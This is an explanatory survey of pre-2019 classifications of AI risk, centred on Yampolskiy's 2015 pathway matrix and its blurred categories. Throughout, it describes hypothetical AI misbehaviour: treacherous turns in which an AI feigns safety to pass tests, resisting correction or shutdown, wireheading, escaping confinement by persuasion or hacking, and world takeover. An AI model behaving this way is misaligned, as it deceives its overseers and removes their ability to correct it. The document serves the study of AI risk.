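# Classifications of AI risk before the accident, misuse and structure split

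## What did these classifications set out to sort?

Classifications of AI risk sort the ways artificial intelligence could do serious harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began a running inventory of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 edition of the inventory held 74 documents and 1,725 risks, and all but five of the documents appeared after 2020. The earlier schemes date from a time when most AI systems did one job each, and their writers had to imagine many of the dangers they sorted.

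Most of that early work came from a small circle writing between 2015 and 2018. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote with Federico Pistono and with Kaj Sotala, who also wrote with Lukas Gloor. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote together, as did Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger. Tobias Baumann wrote about futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. Several of them read one another's drafts. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, thanked Baum, Barrett and Turchin for comments, and five months later Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, thanked Yampolskiy and Sotala. Agreement between their lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

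### Pathways and harms

Yampolskiy's scheme is based on the question "How did AI become hazardous?" The answer is a pathway, meaning the sequence of causes that leads an AI system to do serious harm. Risks can be sorted by pathway or by the resulting harm, just as fires can be sorted by cause, such as arson or faulty wiring, or by what burned, such as houses or warehouses. Slattery and colleagues found both approaches in the documents they collected and could not fit them into one scheme, so they built two, one for causes and one for harms. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same divide among schemes for recording past AI failures. They think it may be useful to keep both kinds, since they answer different questions.

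A chatbot might help a fraudster write to pensioners while posing as their bank. Sorted by type of harm, this is fraud, and the MIT inventory has a category for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Sorted by cause, it could go in several places, even though the pensioners lose the same money. A criminal may have built the chatbot for fraud. The criminal may instead have used an ordinary chatbot, in which case the harm is still deliberate but the maker had no part in the plan. Or the makers may have tried to train the chatbot to refuse such requests and failed, so that a mistake contributed to the crime.

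Timing also divides the case, usually at deployment, the point at which a system goes into use. A chatbot built for fraud was dangerous before deployment, while an ordinary one became dangerous only when the fraudster began using it. Slattery and colleagues discuss an example similar to the second, in which a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, and place it under deliberate action after deployment in Yampolskiy's scheme. The failed refusal is harder to place because the flaw entered during training and the harm came afterwards, so its timing depends on whether one dates the flaw or the harm.

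A third way is to sort by what the AI can do. If a program can only draft letters, the criminal still has to carry out most of the crime. If it can choose the victims, telephone them and move the money, the criminal has much less to do. A system far more capable than any person might run such a scheme for its own purposes. The last way is to sort by outcome. By that measure this case is small, because some people lose their savings but the rest of the world is largely unaffected. Most of the early writers cared about the most severe outcomes, and they borrowed or coined terms for them.

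### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Narrow AI performs well only in a limited domain, as a chess program does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made this distinction less clear. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) described them as the first models to come close to being general-purpose, because a single model could add numbers, summarise a text and write a poem.

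Superintelligence is a level of AI beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's language, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Barrett and Baum define it slightly more strictly, as a system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

The route that most interested these writers was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each version is better at making the next. The argument for it goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. If a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument shows why improvement might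 lead to further improvement, but not how fast this would happen or whether each step would be harder than the one before.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one so rapid that people have no opportunity to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough to permit significant intervention. People therefore can't fix the designers' initial mistakes during a hard takeoff, but a soft takeoff leaves time to correct the system as it grows.

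A system that came out of a takeoff ahead of everyone else might hold a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough technological or other superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more exactly, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies it to the position a leader in powerful AI might reach, for instance through new weapons of mass destruction.

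Whoever fully used such an advantage would become a singleton, a single agent or body with decisive power over the whole world. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or powers using AI compete and none dominates. A singleton need not be hostile. Yampolskiy mentions the hope that a benevolent one could stop anyone from building malevolent AI later, though he thinks this plan would very likely fail.

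Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once strong enough. Yampolskiy describes such a system pretending to be benign for years and passing every relevant test. If that is possible, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one pretending to be safe would produce the same results.

Together, these terms describe a scenario in which people build an AI that can improve itself, it takes off, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Much of the early sorting centred on this scenario. Later critics questioned several of its steps. Burden and colleagues report, for example, that sudden jumps have been rare in the history of technology. They also conclude that the case for serious risk does not depend on a sudden jump, since other writers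 have described plausible disasters in which AI improves gradually.

"Catastrophe" in that story covers outcomes of very different sizes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls "an unrecoverable decline" in humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, though authors set different thresholds. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

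Barrett and Baum decline to set a threshold because it depends on moral questions such as the value of distant generations. For the purposes of their model, they do assume that humanity's losing control of its destiny to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this contestable. A reader who regards permanent loss of control as the loss of humanity's potential would classify the same event as an existential catastrophe, even if the machine had not yet harmed anyone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* disputes the common picture of a single decisive event and adds a second type, in which damage accumulates over time.

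### Accident, misuse and structure

The division that became common in AI policy dates from 11 February 2019, when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk to the two familiar categories of accident and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI for harmful ends, such as faking a voice or a video for a phishing attack. Structural risk is harm without one clear culprit that arises because AI changes incentives and relations between actors, or because those incentives shape how AI is built. The paper's leading example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even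 though no system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

The fraudster's use of the chatbot is misuse. It is also an accident if the chatbot should have refused, and it is partly structural if the company released the chatbot half-tested to keep up with a rival.

### Four tests of a classification

Researchers in older fields had already worked out criteria for classification schemes. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted categories that do not overlap, cover every possibility, leave no doubt about where a case goes, give the same result whoever applies them, could gain general acceptance, and yield some insight. They added that any real scheme will fall short somewhere, because a taxonomy only approximates the world. Whether a scheme gained acceptance is a historical question. For AI risk, the other criteria reduce to four tests: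 whether the categories overlap, whether they cover the field, whether two people would sort a case alike, and whether a category identifies someone who can act.

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) built the first two tests into a formal definition of a taxonomy. A taxonomy has *n* dimensions, and dimension *i* has *kᵢ* characteristics, where *kᵢ* is at least 2. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. If an object has two, the categories overlap, and if it has none, they leave a gap. There are *k₁* × *k₂* × … × *kₙ* possible places, so a scheme with two stages and four causes has eight.

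Few classifications of AI risk meet that standard without a workaround. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems he lists could go in more than one category, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur. Slattery and colleagues make the categories in their scheme of causes exclusive by adding an "Other" option to each dimension, which takes in the risks that would otherwise overlap. About a fifth of the risks fall under "Other" when sorted by who caused them, a quarter when sorted by timing and 30 percent when sorted by intent.

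How much overlap between categories matters depends on the purpose of the classification. If the aim is to count cases, each must fall in only one category, or the totals are meaningless. Someone looking for safeguards may prefer some overlap, because a search for remedies is less likely to miss a danger that appears under two headings. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) makes this argument about several of the early schemes.

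A classification can easily cover every AI disaster and still be of little use. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give the example of dividing disasters by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would place every disaster but teach nothing about them. Gaps still matter, because a classification can leave out a whole kind of danger. Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention. When many companies' systems interact, as stock-trading programs did in the American "flash crash" of 2010, there may be no such intention to classify.

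The third test can be measured, but people have seldom done so. Slattery and colleagues had a single reviewer code each risk, and they say they have not checked whether outsiders could use their categories reliably. Experience with real cases gives reason to check. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on a public collection of reported AI failures, reports that variation between annotators remains a challenge, even with a scheme designed to reduce it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the same database offers several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify one incident differently.

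*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a proper check of how consistently a classification can be applied. Two people independently sorted reported responses to AI incidents, and their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A language model's agreement with each of them was higher, at 0.84 and 0.88. The categories covered what organisations did after a failure, which is usually on record. Agreement about causes may well be lower, because causes often depend on what somebody intended.

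The last test is what a person could do after learning which category a case belongs to. This is the whole point for Critch and Russell, who value a taxonomy for revealing new risks or recommending helpful interventions, and therefore sort by whose actions led to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reason similarly. Calling a harm misuse directs attention to the motives of the person who did it and their access to the technology, while calling it an accident directs attention to the care and competence of engineers. Structural risk fits the test less well because it covers situations in which changing any one party's behaviour would leave the danger much the same. The people who can act on it are those who can influence many parties at once, through domestic regulation or international agreements.

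## How were AI dangers listed before 2015?

Yampolskiy believed his 2015 taxonomy was the first systematic classification of pathways to dangerous AI. Earlier writers had listed AI dangers, but for other purposes, such as surveying every threat to human survival or amusing the readers of a mailing list. They had little evidence. Burden and colleagues describe most thought about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, and the lists of the next fifteen years were still largely thought experiments.

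Most of these lists assume that one well-meaning project builds one AI and gives it the wrong goals. Their writers also drew on one another. Bostrom co-edited the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published his main work on the subject. Turchin later took many of the ideas for his list from that work and from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

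### Sorting by how the world ends

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom treated AI as one threat among many. He graded risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while genocide is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for humanity.

He then divided existential risks by their outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, a stage at which technology has greatly extended human abilities. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

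Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice, once among the bangs and once among the shrieks. It comes fourth among the bangs in a rough order of probability, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In Bostrom's example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. In the shriek version, the superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals, but some kind of posthuman world exists afterwards.

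For an engineer, these two entries describe the same mistake, and the same precautions might prevent both. They are separate only because the list is sorted by outcome. Sorting this way also groups risks with different causes. In another of the shrieks, a small group controls the first superintelligence and deliberately chooses its goals, so that the future reflects the group's peculiar values. That is much closer to misuse than to an accident. Cases can also be hard to place because, as Bostrom admits, nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable.

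The list leaves out every harm from which humanity could recover. Even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as endurable. The AI entries also omit competition between developers, although Bostrom understood that competition could be dangerous. He described how two rivals with advanced nanotechnology might each have reason to arm and strike first, and how nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental war.

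### Mistakes in the goals

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals are good for humanity, and his first list of ways to get it wrong was a joke. *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003) includes a table for a role-playing game in which the players try to build such an AI. Players who fail badly enough roll three ten-sided dice, and the total determines what their AI has done. On a 3, it grants every spoken request literally, whether or not the speaker was making a wish. On a 5, it obeys the will of the majority but gives votes to animals, plants and complex machines. On an 18, it carries out any request that the United Nations General Assembly approves by majority vote.

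The table sorts its entries only by dice roll. In many of them, the AI works but follows a rule its makers got slightly wrong. Plain disaster is not in the table, but the game's rules in *Humor* cover it separately. An ordinary failure at making the AI friendly destroys the world, as does an ordinary success at building a self-improving AI if the players have no skill in making it friendly.

Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two kinds of AI failure in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, they set out to build the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone. His example of a philosophical failure was communism, which many people in the nineteenth century supported with good intentions. An AI built to carry out a mistaken ideal could work as planned and still do great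 harm.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with an old story that he warned might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs held back for testing, then failed in use. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure especially dangerous because the system appears to work until its circumstances change. This resembles a treacherous turn, except that the network has no plan to deceive anyone.

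The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disputed another of Yudkowsky's examples. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training superintelligent machines to seek human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to a draft of the chapter, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm. By then Hibbard had replaced the 2001 proposal with one in which the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement.

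If Hibbard was right that a machine could learn what happiness is, his proposal would not fail technically, but it might still fail philosophically, because maximising happiness may be a bad goal. Its classification therefore depends on how well one expects the training to work. Yudkowsky accepted that the two categories were fuzzy and that a project could fail in both ways.

A larger gap is that both categories assume makers who are trying to help, so neither covers someone who sets out to build a harmful AI and succeeds. Yudkowsky also took seriously a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to reach a key threshold of intelligence. If this effect holds, a list of dangers has little need to cover several AIs developing side by side.

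### Malignant failures

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how an AI with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe. Many AI projects would fail harmlessly because the AI would not do much. Bostrom focused on failures that leave no chance of a second attempt, which he called malignant, and described three kinds. Such failures would happen only if the makers had got a great deal right, since a poorly built AI would be too weak to cause them.

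The first is perverse instantiation, in which the AI achieves its goal as written but in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The legal philosopher John Danaher discussed the main example in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

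Bostrom accepts that such an intelligent machine may well know what its programmers meant. But they gave it the goal of making people happy, not of doing what they meant. It might even use its understanding of their wishes to prepare a treacherous turn.

The word "intentions" is somewhat problematic here because people use AI partly to find solutions they haven't thought of, and a method isn't perverse merely because nobody intended it. The category makes more sense if it covers only methods the programmers would have rejected had they foreseen them.

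In infrastructure profusion, the AI turns more and more of the world into equipment for pursuing its goal. An AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might convert the solar system into a computer, much like the machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper. A modest goal may not prevent this. Consider an AI whose only goal is to maximize the probability that it has made a million paperclips. After it counts them, there is still a small chance *ε* that it has miscounted, so the probability of success is 1 − *ε*. Checking again can reduce the chance of error to a smaller number *ε′*, which raises the probability to 1 − *ε′*. The AI therefore always does better by checking again than by stopping, and a bigger computer would let it check more thoroughly.

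The argument works because the goal doesn't penalize using resources. Katja Grace wrote a summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), and readers who commented on it proposed limiting the AI's energy, its computing time or the area it may touch. Bostrom considered a different fix, letting the AI stop once it is, say, 95 percent sure it has met the goal, but replied that it might still reach 95 percent by some method no human would expect. His reply shows that the fix could fail, but not that it probably would. Danaher found it hard to say how plausible a possibility must be before it counts in an argument about machines far more intelligent than people.

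The last kind, mind crime, harms beings inside the AI's computations. To learn about human psychology, an AI might simulate people in such detail that they are conscious, then destroy them afterward. Yudkowsky had already included a similar outcome in the joke table. On a roll of 22, the AI otherwise works fine, but it turns out to have suffered unbearably throughout its training, and the people it imagined were real and died when it stopped imagining them.

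These three kinds overlap. Danaher calls infrastructure profusion essentially a specific form of perverse instantiation. Mind crime may not belong on the list, depending on what "malignant" means. Grace defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, and a commenter pointed out that living people could carry on as before despite mind crime. *Malignant AI failure mode*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, defines it more broadly as an existential catastrophe. Mind crime could meet that definition, but only on a scale large enough to ruin the future. Another commenter regarded the outcome on a roll of 22 as a qualified success, because the benefits of a friendly AI would far outweigh the suffering.

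Bostrom sorted these failures by how an AI causes harm while pursuing a fixed goal. That leaves out AIs whose goals change, a category that a commenter on Grace's summary proposed adding as "value drift". It also leaves out makers who ask for something plainly harmful. The book discusses multipolar outcomes separately from these failures.

### Failure and misuse of ordinary systems

An earlier and less famous list by Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), came closer to the later division between accident and misuse. It catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, such as when a terrorist obtains the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In the part on computers and networks, a failure hazard is the risk that a system malfunctions, whether by accident or under attack. A misuse hazard is the risk that a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose, as when a later government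 turns a database of citizens against them. Bostrom gave a borderline case of an email program that makes it too easy to send a reply to everyone in the address book, since one could blame either the designer or the user.

Bostrom did not apply this pair of categories to advanced AI. He defined an artificial intelligence hazard as a risk that comes mainly from a program's "cognitive sophistication" and not from the equipment it initially controls. A robot hazard comes from physical capabilities, such as those of a missile-carrying vehicle that can fire on its own initiative. He argued that even a superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers might talk or hack its way out, then persuade people to act for it or seize control of machines.

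This classification sorts dangers by which part of the machine causes them, regardless of the motives of the people involved. The vehicle would be a robot hazard whether it fired by mistake or because its owner wanted to kill someone.

### Sorting remedies instead of dangers

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths. They surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI and sorted them into three groups. Societal proposals ranged from ignoring the problem to regulating AGI or banning it. External constraints limit what an AGI can do from outside, such as by confining it. Internal constraints are part of its design. Examples are an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and value learning, in which the AGI would learn what people value.

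Sorting remedies makes it fairly clear who should act. A legislator can regulate, an operator can confine a system, and a designer can change how it works. But each remedy works only against some dangers. Confinement does not help if the owner wants to let the AGI out, nor does a safe design if the builder refuses to use it. Choosing between remedies therefore requires a view about the dangers, and the survey covered only some of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that AGI could give its owners overwhelming power or help them plan a political takeover, but they concentrated on AGIs that behave harmfully when their owners mean well. Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which came less than a year after the survey appeared online, also covered people who want AI to do harm.

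The survey did depart from the usual picture of a single project. In one of its two arguments for concern, employers automate more and more work to save money, AGIs make a growing share of decisions, and society gradually loses the ability to replace them. This argument involves no sudden event or particular culprit. The other argument is that AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. That could happen if a breakthrough let them run on much less hardware, if they designed ever-faster hardware, or if they became good enough at improving their own software.

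### Sorting by stage of development

Turchin presented a map of AGI failures at a meeting in Moscow in June 2015. It sorted the ways AI could cause human extinction by how far the AI had developed. Some failures could happen before the AI started to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely. During takeoff, the AI might break out of confinement. After taking over the world, it would pursue goals that were openly unfriendly or that looked friendly but were flawed. An advanced AI might also halt because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem, such as discovering that facts alone cannot establish what one ought to do. Halting would be dangerous if people had come to depend on the AI.

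The order of these stages affects the chances of prevention. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had reasoned that an AI's goals would go wrong before it began to improve itself. People would then have a short time to notice, because the AI could not yet hide its goals well. Turchin answered that many goals become dangerous only as their scale grows. In his example, a thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ are an existential risk. The goal is the same throughout, so inspecting it early might reveal nothing wrong.

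Turchin called the map a draft, and he and Denkenberger later developed it into a 2018 paper. Sorting by stage helps show when people could still intervene. It does not separate AIs that reached the same stage for different reasons, such as one whose programmer made a mistake in its goals and one whose maker wanted it to kill.

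## How does Yampolskiy's matrix of 2015 work?

Unlike Turchin's map, Yampolskiy's matrix sorts dangerous systems by cause as well as by stage. He published it in November 2015 and presented it at a workshop in Phoenix, Arizona, the following February. In the workshop version, *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2016), he explained that people who have to handle a dangerous system need to know how it became dangerous. He thought the usual path in films and novels, in which the machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely.

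The rows of the matrix show whether a system acquires its dangerous properties before or after deployment. Three of the four columns cover external causes, which are deliberate action, bad design and the effects of the system's surroundings. The fourth covers internal causes, meaning changes the system makes to itself. Yampolskiy lettered the eight cells a to h, and the table gives one of his examples for each.

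| Stage | On purpose (external) | By mistake (external) | Environment (external) | Independently (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | **a** An insider sabotages the software | **c** The designers give the AI misaligned goals | **e** People receive an AI in an alien signal | **g** A self-improving AI develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | **b** A hacker flips a sign in the fitness function | **d** The AI misreads a spoken command | **f** A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | **h** The AI makes a treacherous turn |

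The matrix gives equal space to a signal from aliens and a programming error. Otjacques (2019) went through all eight cells in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, a study of what companies should disclose about their algorithms. Otjacques read the matrix as an attempt to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely or damaging each one would be.

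### Harm on purpose

Cell a is for AI that someone deliberately made dangerous before its release. Yampolskiy's main examples are robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. Military drones at the time needed a person's approval to kill, but he saw this as a logistical limitation that armies could remove at any time. These examples fit poorly with Bostrom's definition of an AI hazard, which Yampolskiy borrows at the start of his paper, because an armed drone is closer to what Bostrom called a robot hazard.

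Sabotage also belongs in this cell. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access could alter the software before its release. Hackers could change the code of an unfinished project, or someone could deliberately train the system on unsafe data. Criminals might build an AI to break the law for them and so avoid legal responsibility. Yampolskiy expected that better AI would eventually allow practically every crime to be automated.

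In cell b, the developers succeed in making a safe AI, and then someone else makes it dangerous. That person might feed it false information, order it to do something illegal, or infect it with a virus. If the AI cares about its own survival or a particular person, a blackmailer could threaten either. Yampolskiy also imagined activists who believe that all intelligent beings should be free and release an unsafe AI from the laboratory where its makers are testing it.

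In Yampolskiy's example of a flipped sign, an AI has to reduce cancer. It scores each possible action *x* with a formula called a fitness function, −*n*(*x*), where *n*(*x*) is the number of cancer cases that would follow if it took that action. The AI chooses the action with the highest score, which is the one that leaves the fewest cases. If a hacker removes the minus sign, the score becomes *n*(*x*), and the AI chooses whatever causes the most cancer. The change doesn't affect its knowledge of medicine or its ability to plan, so a more capable system would do more harm.

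### Harm by mistake

Yampolskiy called design mistakes probably the most discussed source of future problems. Cell c includes ordinary bugs, goals that conflict with human values, and unwanted drives for independence or dominance. It also includes less familiar risks, such as copying a human brain into a computer without vetting the person, which might give ordinary greed and envy far more power. Another is that teaching machines to respond emotionally might make their behaviour less rational.

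The most important mistake in this cell may be failing to make a system accept correction. Designers often discover other mistakes after release, and they can't fix them if the system prevents them from modifying it or shutting it down.

Cell d covers mistakes that cause trouble once the system is in use. A machine might mishear "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". An interface that reads its user's thoughts might carry out subconscious wishes or nightmares. A machine might also correctly understand a command that the user later regrets. Yampolskiy also put Bostrom's infrastructure profusion here, along with systems that never finish because they keep checking their work.

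Several of his other examples are systems that do their jobs too well. An artificial lawyer might find dangerous loopholes in the law. An AI that protects humanity might, like an overly strict parent, leave people no freedom. A system might also become so intelligent that it could no longer communicate with people, much as people cannot communicate with bacteria.

### The surroundings and the system itself

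The AI in cell e arrives already complete from an unknown source. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life might receive one in a signal, or a computer might find one by randomly searching possible minds. People might also upload the mind of an animal, or run inactive stretches of DNA as if they were a computer program. In all these cases, people would have an AI that nobody had designed for them, and they could not assume it was friendly.

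Cell f covers physical accidents to a system already in use. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally change a single bit, a 0 or a 1, in a computer's memory. If one bit recorded whether an AI was friendly, changing it would make the AI unfriendly. Yampolskiy considered this very unlikely but thought designers should still prepare for it. Otjacques also rated the probability of cell f as very low, and knew of no real case for cell e.

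The last two cells concern recursive self-improvement. In cell g, developers grow an advanced AI from a simpler "seed". As the AI rewrites itself, it might become self-aware or emotional and begin to ignore its built-in rules. Even without such a change, its growing need for resources might harm life on Earth.

Cell h covers self-improving AI that has become more capable than people. Such an AI might fall into wireheading, manipulating its own reward signal instead of doing the work meant to earn the reward. It might conclude that the friendliness its designers added was merely a bias, and remove it. Several AIs that are safe alone might be dangerous together. The cell also includes the treacherous turn and a much milder case that had already happened, in which IBM's question-answering computer Watson began to swear after learning from bad data.

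### Is deliberate harm the worst case?

Yampolskiy mainly wanted to show that AI made harmful on purpose is the most important problem in AI safety. Most safety researchers at the time were working on bad design. He argued that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault, which makes deliberately harmful AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. Some sceptics regarded the dangers as side effects that might never appear in a finished system, and he replied that someone who wants a dangerous AI will make sure they do.

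To state the argument about severity, let *A* be the set of harmful systems that people could build by mistake, and *M* the set that a malicious designer could build. If the designer can copy any mistake, *M* contains everything in *A*, so the worst system in *M* is at least as harmful as the worst system in *A*.

Malicious design could turn out to be no more harmful than bad design, because a badly designed superintelligence might already kill everyone. Malice could then do worse only by causing something worse than extinction. In an article for a general audience, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (Yampolskiy, 2016), Yampolskiy listed harms from least to most undesirable and put the killing of all humankind last, after endless torture. By that ranking, malice could do no more harm than an accident that killed everyone, although he added that a superintelligence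 might invent something worse.

A malicious designer also needs enough skill to copy the mistake. Many of the worst mistakes in the matrix, such as a treacherous turn, require a superintelligence. The argument is therefore stronger for a government that might be able to build one than for a criminal gang that cannot.

In the same article, Yampolskiy described purposeful design as "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) repeated this wording a few months later. This argument differs from the one in the matrix paper, where a malicious designer can choose to add faults. In the later version, a malicious project is as prone to accidents as any other, so the malice adds to the usual dangers. That is plausible, but accidents can also make a weapon fail. For example, a bug in an AI built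 to attack a power grid might stop the attack.

Neither version shows how likely deliberate harm is. Suppose a deliberate attack would do ten times as much damage as an accident but was a hundred times rarer. Accidents would then do ten times as much harm in total, and a safety budget would be better spent on preventing them. Calling deliberate harm the most important problem therefore requires an estimate of its frequency as well as its severity. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed the kinds of people who might attempt deliberate harm and stressed that the frequency of attempts matters, but did not estimate it. An expert who reviewed an early draft of Slattery and colleagues' adaptation of the matrix suggested that later coding should try to record severity and probability because both are highly relevant to policy.

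Yampolskiy gave a rough ranking in his popular article, where he called deliberate action, poor design and the environment "much more likely" causes of danger than a robot rebellion. Including the environment is odd, because its two cells contain alien signals and cosmic rays, and he had described harmful bit flips as highly unlikely. He had also called self-improvement one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. This doesn't contradict the ranking outright, since a rebellion by self-aware robots is only one of the ways self-improvement could go wrong. But the ranking is little help in comparing whole columns.

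Yampolskiy wrote that little could be done against the dangers in cell a or cell b once AI was widespread. This is easier to accept for cell a, where a malicious builder controls the whole design and can leave out every safety feature. Better safety features won't help there unless someone can force the builder to use them. In cell b, the original developers want the system to be safe, and they can restrict access to it, check it for tampering and train it to refuse criminal orders. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker later drew a more practical conclusion from the work on malicious AI, which is that a safety mechanism does not count as working if it cannot resist malicious people. Engineers can apply that standard without knowing whether attacks or accidents are more common.

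Yampolskiy also thought that very little would prevent people from deliberately creating malevolent AI until the law treated it as a crime. In the workshop version he added the difficulty of distinguishing a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon. This difficulty is central to cell a, because weapons are his main examples there. An army that builds an autonomous drone to defend its country will not accept that it has built a malevolent AI.

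Yampolskiy later kept both the four causes and the main claim. In slides from 2023, *Future of AI, Safety & Security* (Yampolskiy, 2023), he still called deliberately dangerous AI the worst kind and the hardest to defend against. His concern is broader in *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity*, a profile published by his employer, the University of Louisville. He says there that nobody can control a superintelligence, and that it could do immense harm of its own volition, through a coding mistake or under malicious direction. If he is right, the distinction between causes matters less for superintelligence than it did in 2015, because good intentions and careful engineering would not be enough to prevent disaster.

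### Where the categories blur

Some of the overlap that Yampolskiy conceded arises because a real case has several causes, as with the fraudster's chatbot, and some arises from how he defined his categories.

The rows are meant to show when a system acquired its dangerous properties. But Yampolskiy's first examples in cell d are bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that a system may "still contain" after deployment. The system had these problems before deployment, so by his definition they belong in cell c. Following the definition would leave little in cell d beyond bad commands and errors introduced during use. To follow his examples instead, a reader would have to classify problems by when they appear.

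The same question arises with a real experiment that Otjacques placed in cell b. Researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system mistook it for a speed limit sign under every test condition. The interference was deliberate and could happen to a system in use, which supports cell b. But the researchers changed only the sign, and the system's weakness was there from the start, so cell c is just as reasonable.

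Yampolskiy never defined deployment. He counted the AI that activists free from a laboratory as a case after deployment, although its owners never intended to deploy it. He admitted that the line was "very blurry" for self-improving systems and suggested dividing them by whether they had surpassed human intelligence. The rows therefore mean something different in the last column than in the rest of the table. An AI that surpassed human intelligence would go in cell h even if nobody had released it from the laboratory.

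The columns are inconsistent too. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what people intended, while "environment" and "independently" describe where the cause came from. Cell h includes both a treacherous turn, which is deliberate deception, and Watson, which was only repeating words it had learned, because the column does not distinguish between an AI that intends harm and one that does not.

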